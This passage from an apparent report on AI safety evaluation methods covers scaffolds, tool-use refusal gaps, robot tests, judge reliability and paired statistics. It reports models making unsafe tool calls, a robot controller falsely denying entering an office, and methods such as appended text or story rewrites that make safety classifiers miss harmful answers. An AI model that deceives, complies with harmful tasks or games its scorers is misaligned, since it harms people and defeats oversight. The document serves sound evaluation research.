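
It is also harder to say when the model should refuse. It may decline at the start, stop halfway or make no tool call. A model that stops after sending the first message has already done some harm. An agent that never finishes may have been unable rather than unwilling to do the task. Evaluators should therefore record separately whether the model declined, whether it attempted a harmful step and whether it completed the task.

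In the main part of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras tested the effect of the scaffold alone by keeping the benchmark questions the same.

### The same questions inside three scaffolds

Gringras tested the five models from the format experiment plus Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered 800 questions from BBQ, 817 from TruthfulQA, 500 on sycophancy, and 500 from XSTest and OR-Bench. The models answered these questions directly and through three scaffolds.

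- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator and a scratchpad, for up to five rounds.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the results.

After exclusions, there were 60,112 scored answers.

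| Method | Safe answers | Difference from direct use, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Gringras decided in advance to treat results within 2 points of direct use as equivalent to it, and the first two scaffolds meet that standard. The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents because the scaffold called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with the relevant records. About three-quarters of these runs therefore used a single call, much like direct use.

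The multi-agent average combines larger changes in opposite directions. The score on TruthfulQA rose by 4.1 points, but accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instructions to look for biased answers may have caused this drop. In a follow-up, Gringras used chains of four calls and varied only the review instructions. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points for every model. With strict instructions to check for bias, it fell for all six, by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22 points (Mistral Large 2). Evaluators who test a scaffold should publish its internal prompts, because different critic instructions could change the result.

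Only 125 of the 2,617 questions were requests that a model should refuse. They belong to the combined XSTest and OR-Bench set, which also has 375 harmless requests. Map-reduce raised the score on this set by 8.4 points, partly because some models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate, for example, fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, with its refusal rate on them falling from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because the set has three harmless requests for every harmful one, a scaffold that simply makes a model less willing to refuse can improve its score.

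### Why splitting the question lowered the score

The losses under map-reduce came from TruthfulQA, where the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, and BBQ, where it fell by about 8 points. Both are multiple-choice tests. Gringras recorded what each call received in a sample of runs and found that the answer options disappeared partway through:

1. The first call receives the whole question, including any options, and writes the sub-questions. Options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs at this step.
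2. Each worker call receives one sub-question. Only 8 of 423 worker inputs contained options.
3. The workers answer as if the question were open-ended.
4. The last call receives the original question and options along with the workers' answers, and chooses an option.

The last call could therefore see the options, but it had to combine them with answers that the workers had written without seeing them. To test whether this caused the loss, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA in each condition.

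| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably explain most of the loss for Opus 4.6, DeepSeek and Mistral. The confidence interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%, which is too wide to tell whether the same is true there. Something else must have lowered Llama 4's score. The added note complicates these results because it might have helped the workers in other ways.

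Longer reasoning alone does not seem to cause the drop in accuracy. In a separate test on 200 questions, asking five models to reason before answering, without splitting the question, changed their accuracy by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points.

Removing the options cannot be the whole explanation either, since models scored higher on the open versions of BBQ and TruthfulQA in the format experiment. Every call in that experiment received the full question, whereas a map-reduce worker receives only part of the problem, and its answer may not fit any of the options given to the last call. Evaluators testing a pipeline should save the input to every call, because they cannot tell from the final answer that the task changed.

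### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but the scores of individual models changed much more. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of direct answers and 32.2% of map-reduce answers, a fall of 16.8 points. Llama 4's rate rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

One possible reason is that some sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions and others left them out. A worker that isn't given the user's views can't adjust its answer to match them. Opus 4.6 repeated such details for about half of the questions, and it resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% when it left the details out. Llama 4 repeated them for about a quarter of the questions and resisted in 12.4% of those cases, compared with 35.8% when it left them out. But the models wrote the sub-questions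 themselves, so the questions where they repeated the user's views may have differed in other ways.

### How far to trust the scaffold experiment

Gringras is the study's only author and built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus 4.6 from the results reduces the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but the loss remains clear. Favouritism toward Opus 4.6 is unlikely to explain that loss, because Opus 4.6 had the largest drop of the six models. Favouritism could still have affected the comparison of models in direct use. Gringras has released the code and calls for a separate team to replicate the study using software built with another model.

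The results have also changed between versions. In February 2026, Gringras's post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reported a sycophancy score of 6.0% for Gemini, the lowest of the six. The October version leaves out all 2,000 of Gemini's sycophancy answers because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. The overall map-reduce loss was 7.3 points in both versions.

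### The same harmful requests in chat and with tools

Gringras's scaffolds had no tools that could do damage. AgentHarm, a benchmark of agent misuse, is closer to what worries people about agents. According to UK AISI, it contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. It measures whether agents refuse and whether they remain capable after an attack on their safeguards.

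Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models AgentHarm's requests unchanged while varying the surrounding instructions and tools. They averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction. In the table, "agent prompt" means a system prompt that encourages tool use, although no tools are available. In the next condition, the models could see the relevant tools but were told to reply in words.

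| Model | Refusals in chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible, reply in words | Instructed to call tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
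| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |

Every model refused less often when told to call tools than in chat, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the size of its drop. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused about equally often in chat, but with tools Gemma refused 78.0% of the requests and Llama refused 9.6%.

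Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that seeing the tools weakens refusal even without an instruction to use them. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall fall in refusals, because the scoring method changed when the tools were introduced. A judge model scored the first two conditions, while the researchers scored the other two by searching the output for calls to the tools needed for the harmful task. If they counted every answer without such a call as a refusal, the refusals in the third condition may include answers that gave harmful help in words, as instructed. They may also have overcounted compliance, since a model might make a harmless first call and refuse at the next step.

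Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used a measure that follows individual requests from one setting to the other. They wrote requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave five open models tools such as one for placing trades and one for changing a student's grade. Twenty fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, for example those that requested protected data or claimed to skip an approval. Their main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe call when the model had tools:

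$$\Delta = \frac{n_{\text{refused in chat, unsafe with tools}}}{n_{\text{refused in chat}}}$$

Qwen3 14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made unsafe tool calls for about 150 of those 289 requests, so its Δ is 52%.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all requests | Unsafe calls after a chat refusal (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
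| Mistral 7B Instruct | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

These figures also imply that Llama 3.1 70B made an unsafe tool call for about 48% of the requests it had not refused in chat, twice the rate for those it had refused. For Qwen3, the rates are 62% and 52%, so its chat refusals were of little use for predicting what it would do with tools.

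The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the runs with harmless requests and tools, so false alarms cannot explain most of the unsafe calls. Differences in wording might explain some of them, because Gupta and colleagues adapted the requests to each setting and named specific tools in the tool versions. Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt reduced Δ from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

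Their experiment builds on *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which found the same kind of gap in every model tested. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a smaller gap using harmful requests that combine text and images. Tools raised the share of requests that models failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The direction is consistent across these studies, but the size varies too much to estimate how far another model's refusal rate would fall.

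### Failing without refusing

Command R rarely used tools, so it looks like the safest model in Gupta and colleagues' table. It made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Even for harmless requests, it used a tool only 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. A version that was better at using tools could therefore be more dangerous even if it were just as willing to refuse.

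*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares scientific agents with the models they are built on. In one setting, an agent called DrugAgent had an average attack success rate of 1.3% and an average refusal rate of 8.7%, so about 90% of its answers were neither successful attacks nor explicit refusals. Reporting only the attack success rate would make the agent look very cautious.

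An agent can also be less capable than its underlying model but more harmful. In another setting, DrugAgent scored 34 points lower than its underlying model on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, but its attack success rate was 70 points higher. Some agents refuse more often than the model alone. Under an automated jailbreak method, placing GPT-5.2 inside an agent called CACTUS raised its refusal rate from 10% to 40% and lowered the attack success rate from 56% to 36%. The GPT-5.2 figures come from a single run of 50 requests.

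Harmless versions of the agent tasks help distinguish inability from caution. If an agent completes 90% of the harmless tasks and 10% of the harmful ones, inability probably doesn't explain the difference. If it completes 10% of both, its low completion rate on the harmful tasks is almost no evidence about its safety.

### Asking for a program

Rodríguez and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both tested calls to ready-made tools. Their results do not show how models respond when the same request requires writing a program, which also raises some separate problems.

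Many harmful requests have no sensible code version. A request for a program that sends fraudulent messages is natural, but one for a program that encourages self-harm is contrived. As with questions converted from multiple choice, evaluators should compare the two tasks using only the requests that can be converted.

Scoring is difficult because the text around the code may not match what the code does. A model can add a warning to a working harmful program, or agree to help and then supply an empty outline. The scorer has to judge the program itself, if necessary by running it in an environment isolated from real systems.

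Summarising and repairing a program that the user supplies are both transformation tasks, but a summary of a malicious program may add nothing to what the user has, while a repair could make a broken one work. OpenAI's rules let a model rework text but not correct instructions for a harmful activity, so a model following them should probably refuse the repair.

### Moving from text to robots

In September 2026, a group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, which tests whether models will carry out dangerous instructions with real robot arms. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* that three systems were given each of five instructions 20 times. The systems refused on safety grounds in 22 of the 300 trials.

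That total needs some explanation. One of the systems, MolmoAct2, turns camera images and instructions directly into movements and has no way to refuse in words. The 22 refusals therefore came from the 200 trials of the other two systems, which completed the tasks this often:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra, completed out of 20 | Claude Fable 5.1, completed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing a baby doll | 17 | 0 |
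| Heating a can of compressed air | 12 | 16 |
| Putting a screwdriver in a toaster | 7 | 6 |
| Putting a power bank in water | 14 | 8 |
| Pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup | 10 | 4 |

Fable refused all 20 requests to stab the doll and never refused another task on safety grounds. Astra made only two safety refusals. The figure in the title of Downing's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (2026) is for Astra alone. MolmoAct2 completed six tasks, mostly because it could not carry out the movements, so its low completion rate is not a sign of caution.

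Several instructions did not mention the danger. In the chemical task, for instance, the instruction was to pour two containers into the same cup, and the system had to read the labels to recognise the risk. A system that obeyed may have missed the danger or ignored it. Popular AI does not describe a matched text condition, in which the models would have received the same scenes in writing. Without that comparison, the results cannot show whether controlling a robot made the models less likely to refuse.

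*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then as scenes in which the model controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and in 62 of 100, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

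Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results do not show how often such failures would happen in a home or office. They attribute much of the problem to models misunderstanding their surroundings. That could explain the knife incident, if Haiku did not realise what it was carrying or to whom. It explains the false denials less convincingly, because Fable at least suspected the truth. Better vision might prevent incidents like the one with the knife, but the false denials are a problem of honesty that the written test had missed.

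## Scoring answers when the task has changed

A scorer's sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers it flags as unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe answers it passes. Developers usually measure both on the kind of answer their own benchmark produces. If either figure changes with the task, the benchmark result can change even if the model behaves just as safely as before.

Such changes are likely because scorers rely on cues. A classifier trained on direct answers may have learned that an apology signals a refusal and numbered steps signal compliance, but a summary of a harmful request may contain neither. A judge model given only the answer cannot distinguish a hateful sentence that the evaluated model produced on its own from one in a translation the user asked for.

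### The same content in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured the effect of style alone. They took 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. People who had not seen the original labels then labelled the rewrites, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. The table shows how four safety classifiers handled the original answers and the stories.

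| Classifier | Harmful answers missed, original → story | Safe answers flagged, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

The HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original answers but only 39 of the stories. An evaluator who switched the task to storytelling could therefore report a 16-point gain in safety that came entirely from the classifier. Bulleted lists slightly improved every classifier's accuracy. Each percentage in the table is based on only 50 answers, so Llama Guard's small changes may be noise.

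Eiras and colleagues also added long harmless passages to the end of the answers. WildGuard then missed every harmful answer, and the HarmBench classifier missed up to 94% of them as the passages grew longer. They designed this as an attack on the scorer, but an ordinary task could have a similar effect, such as translating a long document that contains one harmful paragraph among many harmless ones.

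Models also differ in style. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) scored about 5.3 million answers with the HarmBench classifier and a classifier from StrongREJECT. The two attack success rates differed by up to 24 percentage points, depending on which model wrote the answers, even though all the models in that comparison were derived from Mistral 7B.

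*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results for four common safety judges. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges on average performed only slightly better than guessing. For direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B.

These figures probably understate how well the judges do in ordinary use. The researchers asked people to label only answers that the StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The figures suggest that judges do worse on difficult answers, and a task shift may produce many of those.

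### Four classifiers on the same answers

Gugg and colleagues ran every model answer through the classifiers from all four of their benchmarks. They measured how well each pair agreed using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers that both scorers label the same way, and *p*ₑ is the share they would label the same way by chance if each kept its overall rate of unsafe labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

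Suppose two scorers each flag 5 of 100 answers, with only one answer in common. They agree on 92 answers, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only about 0.16.

Gugg and colleagues report 24 kappas, of which 22 are below 0.20. The other two are 0.384, between the Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench classifiers on HarmBench, and 0.331, between Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier on RealToxicityPrompts. Gugg and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign of how subjective automated safety evaluation is, and suspect that the two higher values reflect shared training data or similar model designs.

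A simpler explanation is that the classifiers detect different things. The Do-Not-Answer classifier detects refusals, the HarmBench classifier detects fulfilled requests, and the other two detect toxic or hateful text. The two pairs with the most similar purposes also have the two highest kappas. Polite instructions for a burglary, for example, should count as unsafe on HarmBench and non-toxic on Perspective, and both labels would be correct.

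Kappa also cannot be high when one scorer flags far more answers than the other. If a refusal detector marks 60 of 100 summaries as non-refusals and a toxicity classifier flags 3 of those 60, kappa is only 0.04, even though every summary flagged as toxic is also marked as a non-refusal.

The low kappas are therefore weak evidence that any of the classifiers is wrong. They also don't show whether changing the task reduced agreement, because Gugg and colleagues give one value per benchmark without separating direct answers from summaries. A better test would report agreement separately for each task, using scorers that apply the same definition of harm.

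### Strict and lenient judges

Even scorers with the same purpose can give very different results. *SG-Bench* used four of them to judge the same answers to jailbreak prompts. These are the failure rates:

| Model tested | Llama Guard | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.48% | 13.21% | 29.31% | 28.96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.86% | 16.19% | 29.83% | 38.74% |
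| InternLM2 7B Chat | 30.28% | 32.38% | 45.11% | 41.20% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 34.82% | 36.42% | 55.16% | 41.92% |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 37.94% | 49.13% | 59.79% | 53.06% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 43.88% | 61.28% | 70.54% | 64.91% |

Llama Guard scored 14.86% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers as failures, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 38.74% of its own answers as failures. The researchers note that the models' ranking stayed the same, and the table shows this for all four scorers, but the gaps between models were less stable. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 15.4 points safer than InternLM2 by Llama Guard's labels, but only 2.5 points safer by its own labels.

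A stable ranking is reassuring when choosing between models on one task, but it is much less useful for measuring the effect of a task shift, which requires comparing the same model's results on two tasks. A scorer that was 20 points stricter on summaries than on direct answers could make every model look less safe on summaries without changing their order.

Evaluators who use a judge model may also need to rewrite its instructions for the new task, which can change its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested judges with scoring instructions that differed in wording but not in meaning. Beyond the changes seen when the same prompt was repeated, rewording changed 7.6% of Gemini Flash's verdicts and about 3.5% for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. Rewording caused no extra changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 6% of its verdicts changed on repetition alone. It therefore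 seems sensible to change the instructions only where the new task requires it, and to score some answers twice to see how much the verdicts vary.

### Keyword searches and parsing errors

Simple scoring programs apply their rules consistently, but they can repeat the same error across many answers. In an earlier version of the scaffold study, Gringras detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. When a judge model rescored the 11,622 answers, its agreement with the keyword search was low (kappa = 0.35). In a separate check, two judge models agreed much better with each other (kappa = 0.86 on 3,451 labels).

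Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings. An apparent 14.2-point softening in DeepSeek's handling of borderline questions became a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction when a judge scored the answers instead. The share of calls within the scaffold that seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. Only the fall in over-refusal under map-reduce was similar with both methods (15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge). Gringras argues that a keyword search can mistake an agent's lengthy reasoning for partial compliance. Scaffolds often produce longer text, so this error can look like an effect of the scaffold.

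Multiple-choice scoring can fail in a similar way. While comparing ready-made agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on factual questions about AI. The scoring program treated a capital letter standing alone as the answer, so it counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as the chosen option. One framework's answers averaged 765 characters and the other's were usually a single letter, so the error mostly affected the first. Accepting only the letters A to E reduced the gap to 15 points, but the program could still count the word "A" at the start of a sentence as an answer.

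In another test, the program left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so the models could not choose any of them. No model in any framework chose "unknown", which looked like a dramatic increase in bias. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and answers. An analysis that repeated the calculations under many different assumptions had missed the parsing error.

### Checking the scorer in each task

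These failures suggest a procedure that an evaluator can follow before comparing two tasks.

1. Draw a random sample of answers from each task and have people label them using that task's scoring rule. The labellers should see the full instruction and answer but not the scorer's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls people towards it.
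2. Calculate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity separately for each task, and for each model if possible. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for a new attack or defence. That is enough to reveal a serious failure but not to measure the error rates precisely. If 9% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 100 will contain only about nine of them, so the evaluator will usually need more labels to estimate sensitivity.
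3. Run every answer from both tasks through at least two scorers that use the same definition of harm. If they disagree about how much the result changed, the change may come from the scoring. Agreement is weaker evidence, because scorers often make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when the other three judges had all mislabelled an answer, the fourth was usually wrong as well.
4. Read raw answers, starting with those on which the scorers disagree and those whose label changed between tasks. Some should come from the answers on which every scorer agreed, since shared errors would otherwise go unnoticed. The evaluator should read the exact prompts too.

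### Correcting the observed rate

Once the evaluator knows the scorer's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of unsafe labels. Let *θ* be the true share of unsafe answers, *p* the share that the scorer flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The scorer correctly flags some unsafe answers and wrongly flags some safe ones:

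$$p = \mathrm{Se}\,\theta + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

Suppose a scorer flags 10% of a model's direct answers and 28% of its summaries. Human labels show that it catches unsafe answers equally well in both tasks but raises far more false alarms on summaries.

| | Direct answers | Summaries |
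|---|---|---|
| Observed unsafe rate | 10% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Corrected unsafe rate | 9.1% | 11.4% |

The 18-point rise shrinks to 2.3 points after correcting for the scorer's errors. The scorer flags 280 of 1,000 summaries as unsafe, but only about 114 are. It catches 103 of those and wrongly flags 177 of the 886 safe summaries.

The error rates must come from the task being scored. If the evaluator used the specificity for direct answers in both columns, the corrected rate for summaries would be 29.5%, further from the true rate than the observed 28%.

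The corrected rate is also less certain than the observed one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}$$

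where *n* is the number of answers scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers that people labelled to measure the scorer's errors.

With 1,000 scored answers and 100 human labels of each kind per task, the 95% confidence interval for the summaries runs from about 1% to 22%. Treating the two tasks as independent gives an interval for the change that runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 14. The evaluator could say that most of the apparent increase came from the scorer, but not whether the model had become safer or less safe.

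About 85% of the variance for summaries comes from the specificity estimate, so labeling more safe answers would reduce it most. Labeling 400 instead of 100 would narrow the margin of error from about 11 points to 6. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, such as ten answers of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

### When the correction is unstable

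*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by ten percentage points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the scorer flags safe and unsafe answers at the same rate, and no correction is possible.

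Too few human labels can also produce corrected rates below zero, which are impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity estimate for one film catalogue rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The same can happen when unsafe answers are rare. If a scorer with the example's error rates for direct answers flagged only 1% of answers, the corrected rate would be −1.1%. Rounding this up to zero would hide that a very low rate cannot be distinguished from the scorer's false alarms with these data.

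Lee and colleagues argue that the correction remains unbiased even if the labelled answers come from a different distribution than the test answers. This holds only if the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, and a task shift may well change them. Reusing the scorer's error rates across models relies on the same assumption, which is doubtful given the differences that Beyer and colleagues found.

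Having people label only the flagged answers corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the scorer missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the attack success rate by the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, so the corrected rate can never be higher than the observed one.

If the evaluator can label some of the test answers themselves, a simpler method avoids most of these problems. In the example, people could label 100 of the 280 flagged summaries and 100 of the 720 that passed. They would expect to find about 37% of the first group and 1.6% of the second unsafe. Weighting these figures by the size of each group gives 0.28 × 0.37 + 0.72 × 0.016, or about 11.4%, the same as before. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, compared with 11 for the formula with the same number of labels.

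## Analysing paired results and reporting them

A task shift gives every item two labels, one from the original task and one from the new task. An evaluator who compares only the overall rates cannot tell which items' labels changed.

For example, two models might each give harmful answers to 80 of 200 items in the original task and to 60 in the new one. With model A, 22 answers become harmless and 2 become harmful. With model B, 56 become harmless and 36 become harmful. An analysis that treats the two tasks as separate samples gives both models the same result, a fall of 10 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 19.3. A paired analysis narrows A's interval to between 5.4 and 14.6 points but leaves B's unchanged, because many of B's answers changed in each direction.

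Changes in individual results sometimes nearly cancel out in the overall accuracy. On Gringras's factual questions about AI, the map-reduce scaffold switched 30.9% of the results between right and wrong, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

### A worked example

In the summarising experiment, Mistral 7B's attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 89% to 13%. Gugg and colleagues do not report how many items changed in each direction, but readers can work this out from the rates and the paired odds ratio.

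Let *b* be the number of items that changed from harmful to harmless and *c* the number that changed the other way. The rates correspond to 178 and 26 harmful answers out of 200, so *b* − *c* = 152. The paired odds ratio is *b*/*c* = 39. Only *b* = 156 and *c* = 4 satisfy both equations, which gives this table:

| | Summary harmful | Summary not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer harmful | 22 | 156 | 178 |
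| Direct answer not harmful | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

The reconstructed table is correct only if the published rates and ratio come from the same 200 items. "Harmful" here means HarmBench's classifier labelled the answer as fulfilling the request.

The difference between the tasks is (156 − 4)/200, or 76 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69 to 83. McNemar's test then checks whether the changes are more one-sided than chance would explain. If the task made no difference, an item that changed would be equally likely to go either way, so about 80 of the 160 changed items should have gone in each direction. The 40 items that kept their label play no part in the test. With Edwards' continuity correction, which subtracts 1 to make the test slightly more cautious, the statistic is

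$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|156-4|-1)^2}{156+4}\approx 142.5$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For a value of 142.5, the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance (the p-value) is below 10⁻³¹.

A tiny p-value does not show whether the change came from the model's judgement, the wording of the prompt or the classifier. Testing 2,000 items instead of 200 would make the p-value smaller but would not identify the cause.

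The odds ratio ignores the size of the test. A ratio of 39 could come from 39 items improving and one getting worse out of 10,000, a change of less than half a percentage point. It therefore makes sense to publish all four counts along with the difference, which also lets readers check the arithmetic.

When only a few items change, the exact binomial version of the test is more reliable. Successful attacks on Llama 2 fell from 7 to 4. Even if three items improved and none got worse, the exact p-value would be 0.25, so the drop could be due to chance.

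### Repeated runs and related answers

Some items change label even when the model's behaviour has not changed. If a scorer mislabels 5% of answers at random, about 19 of 200 items will receive different labels in two tasks that a model handles identically. Models available online also do not reproduce their own answers exactly from one run to the next, so *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from the same models repeatedly.

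A simple check is to run the original task twice and count the items whose results change. If 18 change between those two runs and 20 change between the original task and the summary task, the new task has probably had little effect.

Repeated runs make the result for each item more precise, but they do not add new items. Five models that answer 200 items in three wordings produce 3,000 answers, but the models often refuse the same requests. If answers to the same item have a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 answers estimate the average rate about as precisely as 577 independent answers would. A confidence interval that treats all 3,000 as independent will be too narrow.

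One solution is a bootstrap that resamples whole items:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats.
2. For each item drawn, keep all its answers, from every model, wording and task.
3. Calculate the difference between the tasks.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

This method often produces a narrower interval for a difference between tasks than an analysis that assumes independence, because an item that is hard in one task tends to be hard in the other. In Gringras's scaffold experiment, the ReAct scaffold lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, with an interval for the change from −1.2 to −0.2 when Gringras resampled items and from −1.7 to +0.2 under the assumption of independence. Because the second interval includes zero, an analysis that wrongly assumed independence would have missed this small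 but statistically significant effect.

Resampling items does not show whether a result would hold for other models. When Gringras left out Gemini, the ReAct effect halved to −0.4 points and was no longer significant.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Gugg and colleagues compared direct answers with summaries for five models on six sets of items, for 30 comparisons in total, and used a significance threshold of 0.05 throughout. If summarising had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 79% chance of at least one significant result. Mistral's change on HarmBench would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons, but a result just under the threshold might not.

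The Holm correction limits the chance of any false finding across a set of comparisons. The evaluator sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For 30 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0017. Gringras applied this correction to the three main scaffold comparisons, which raised the p-value for ReAct from 0.009 to 0.017.

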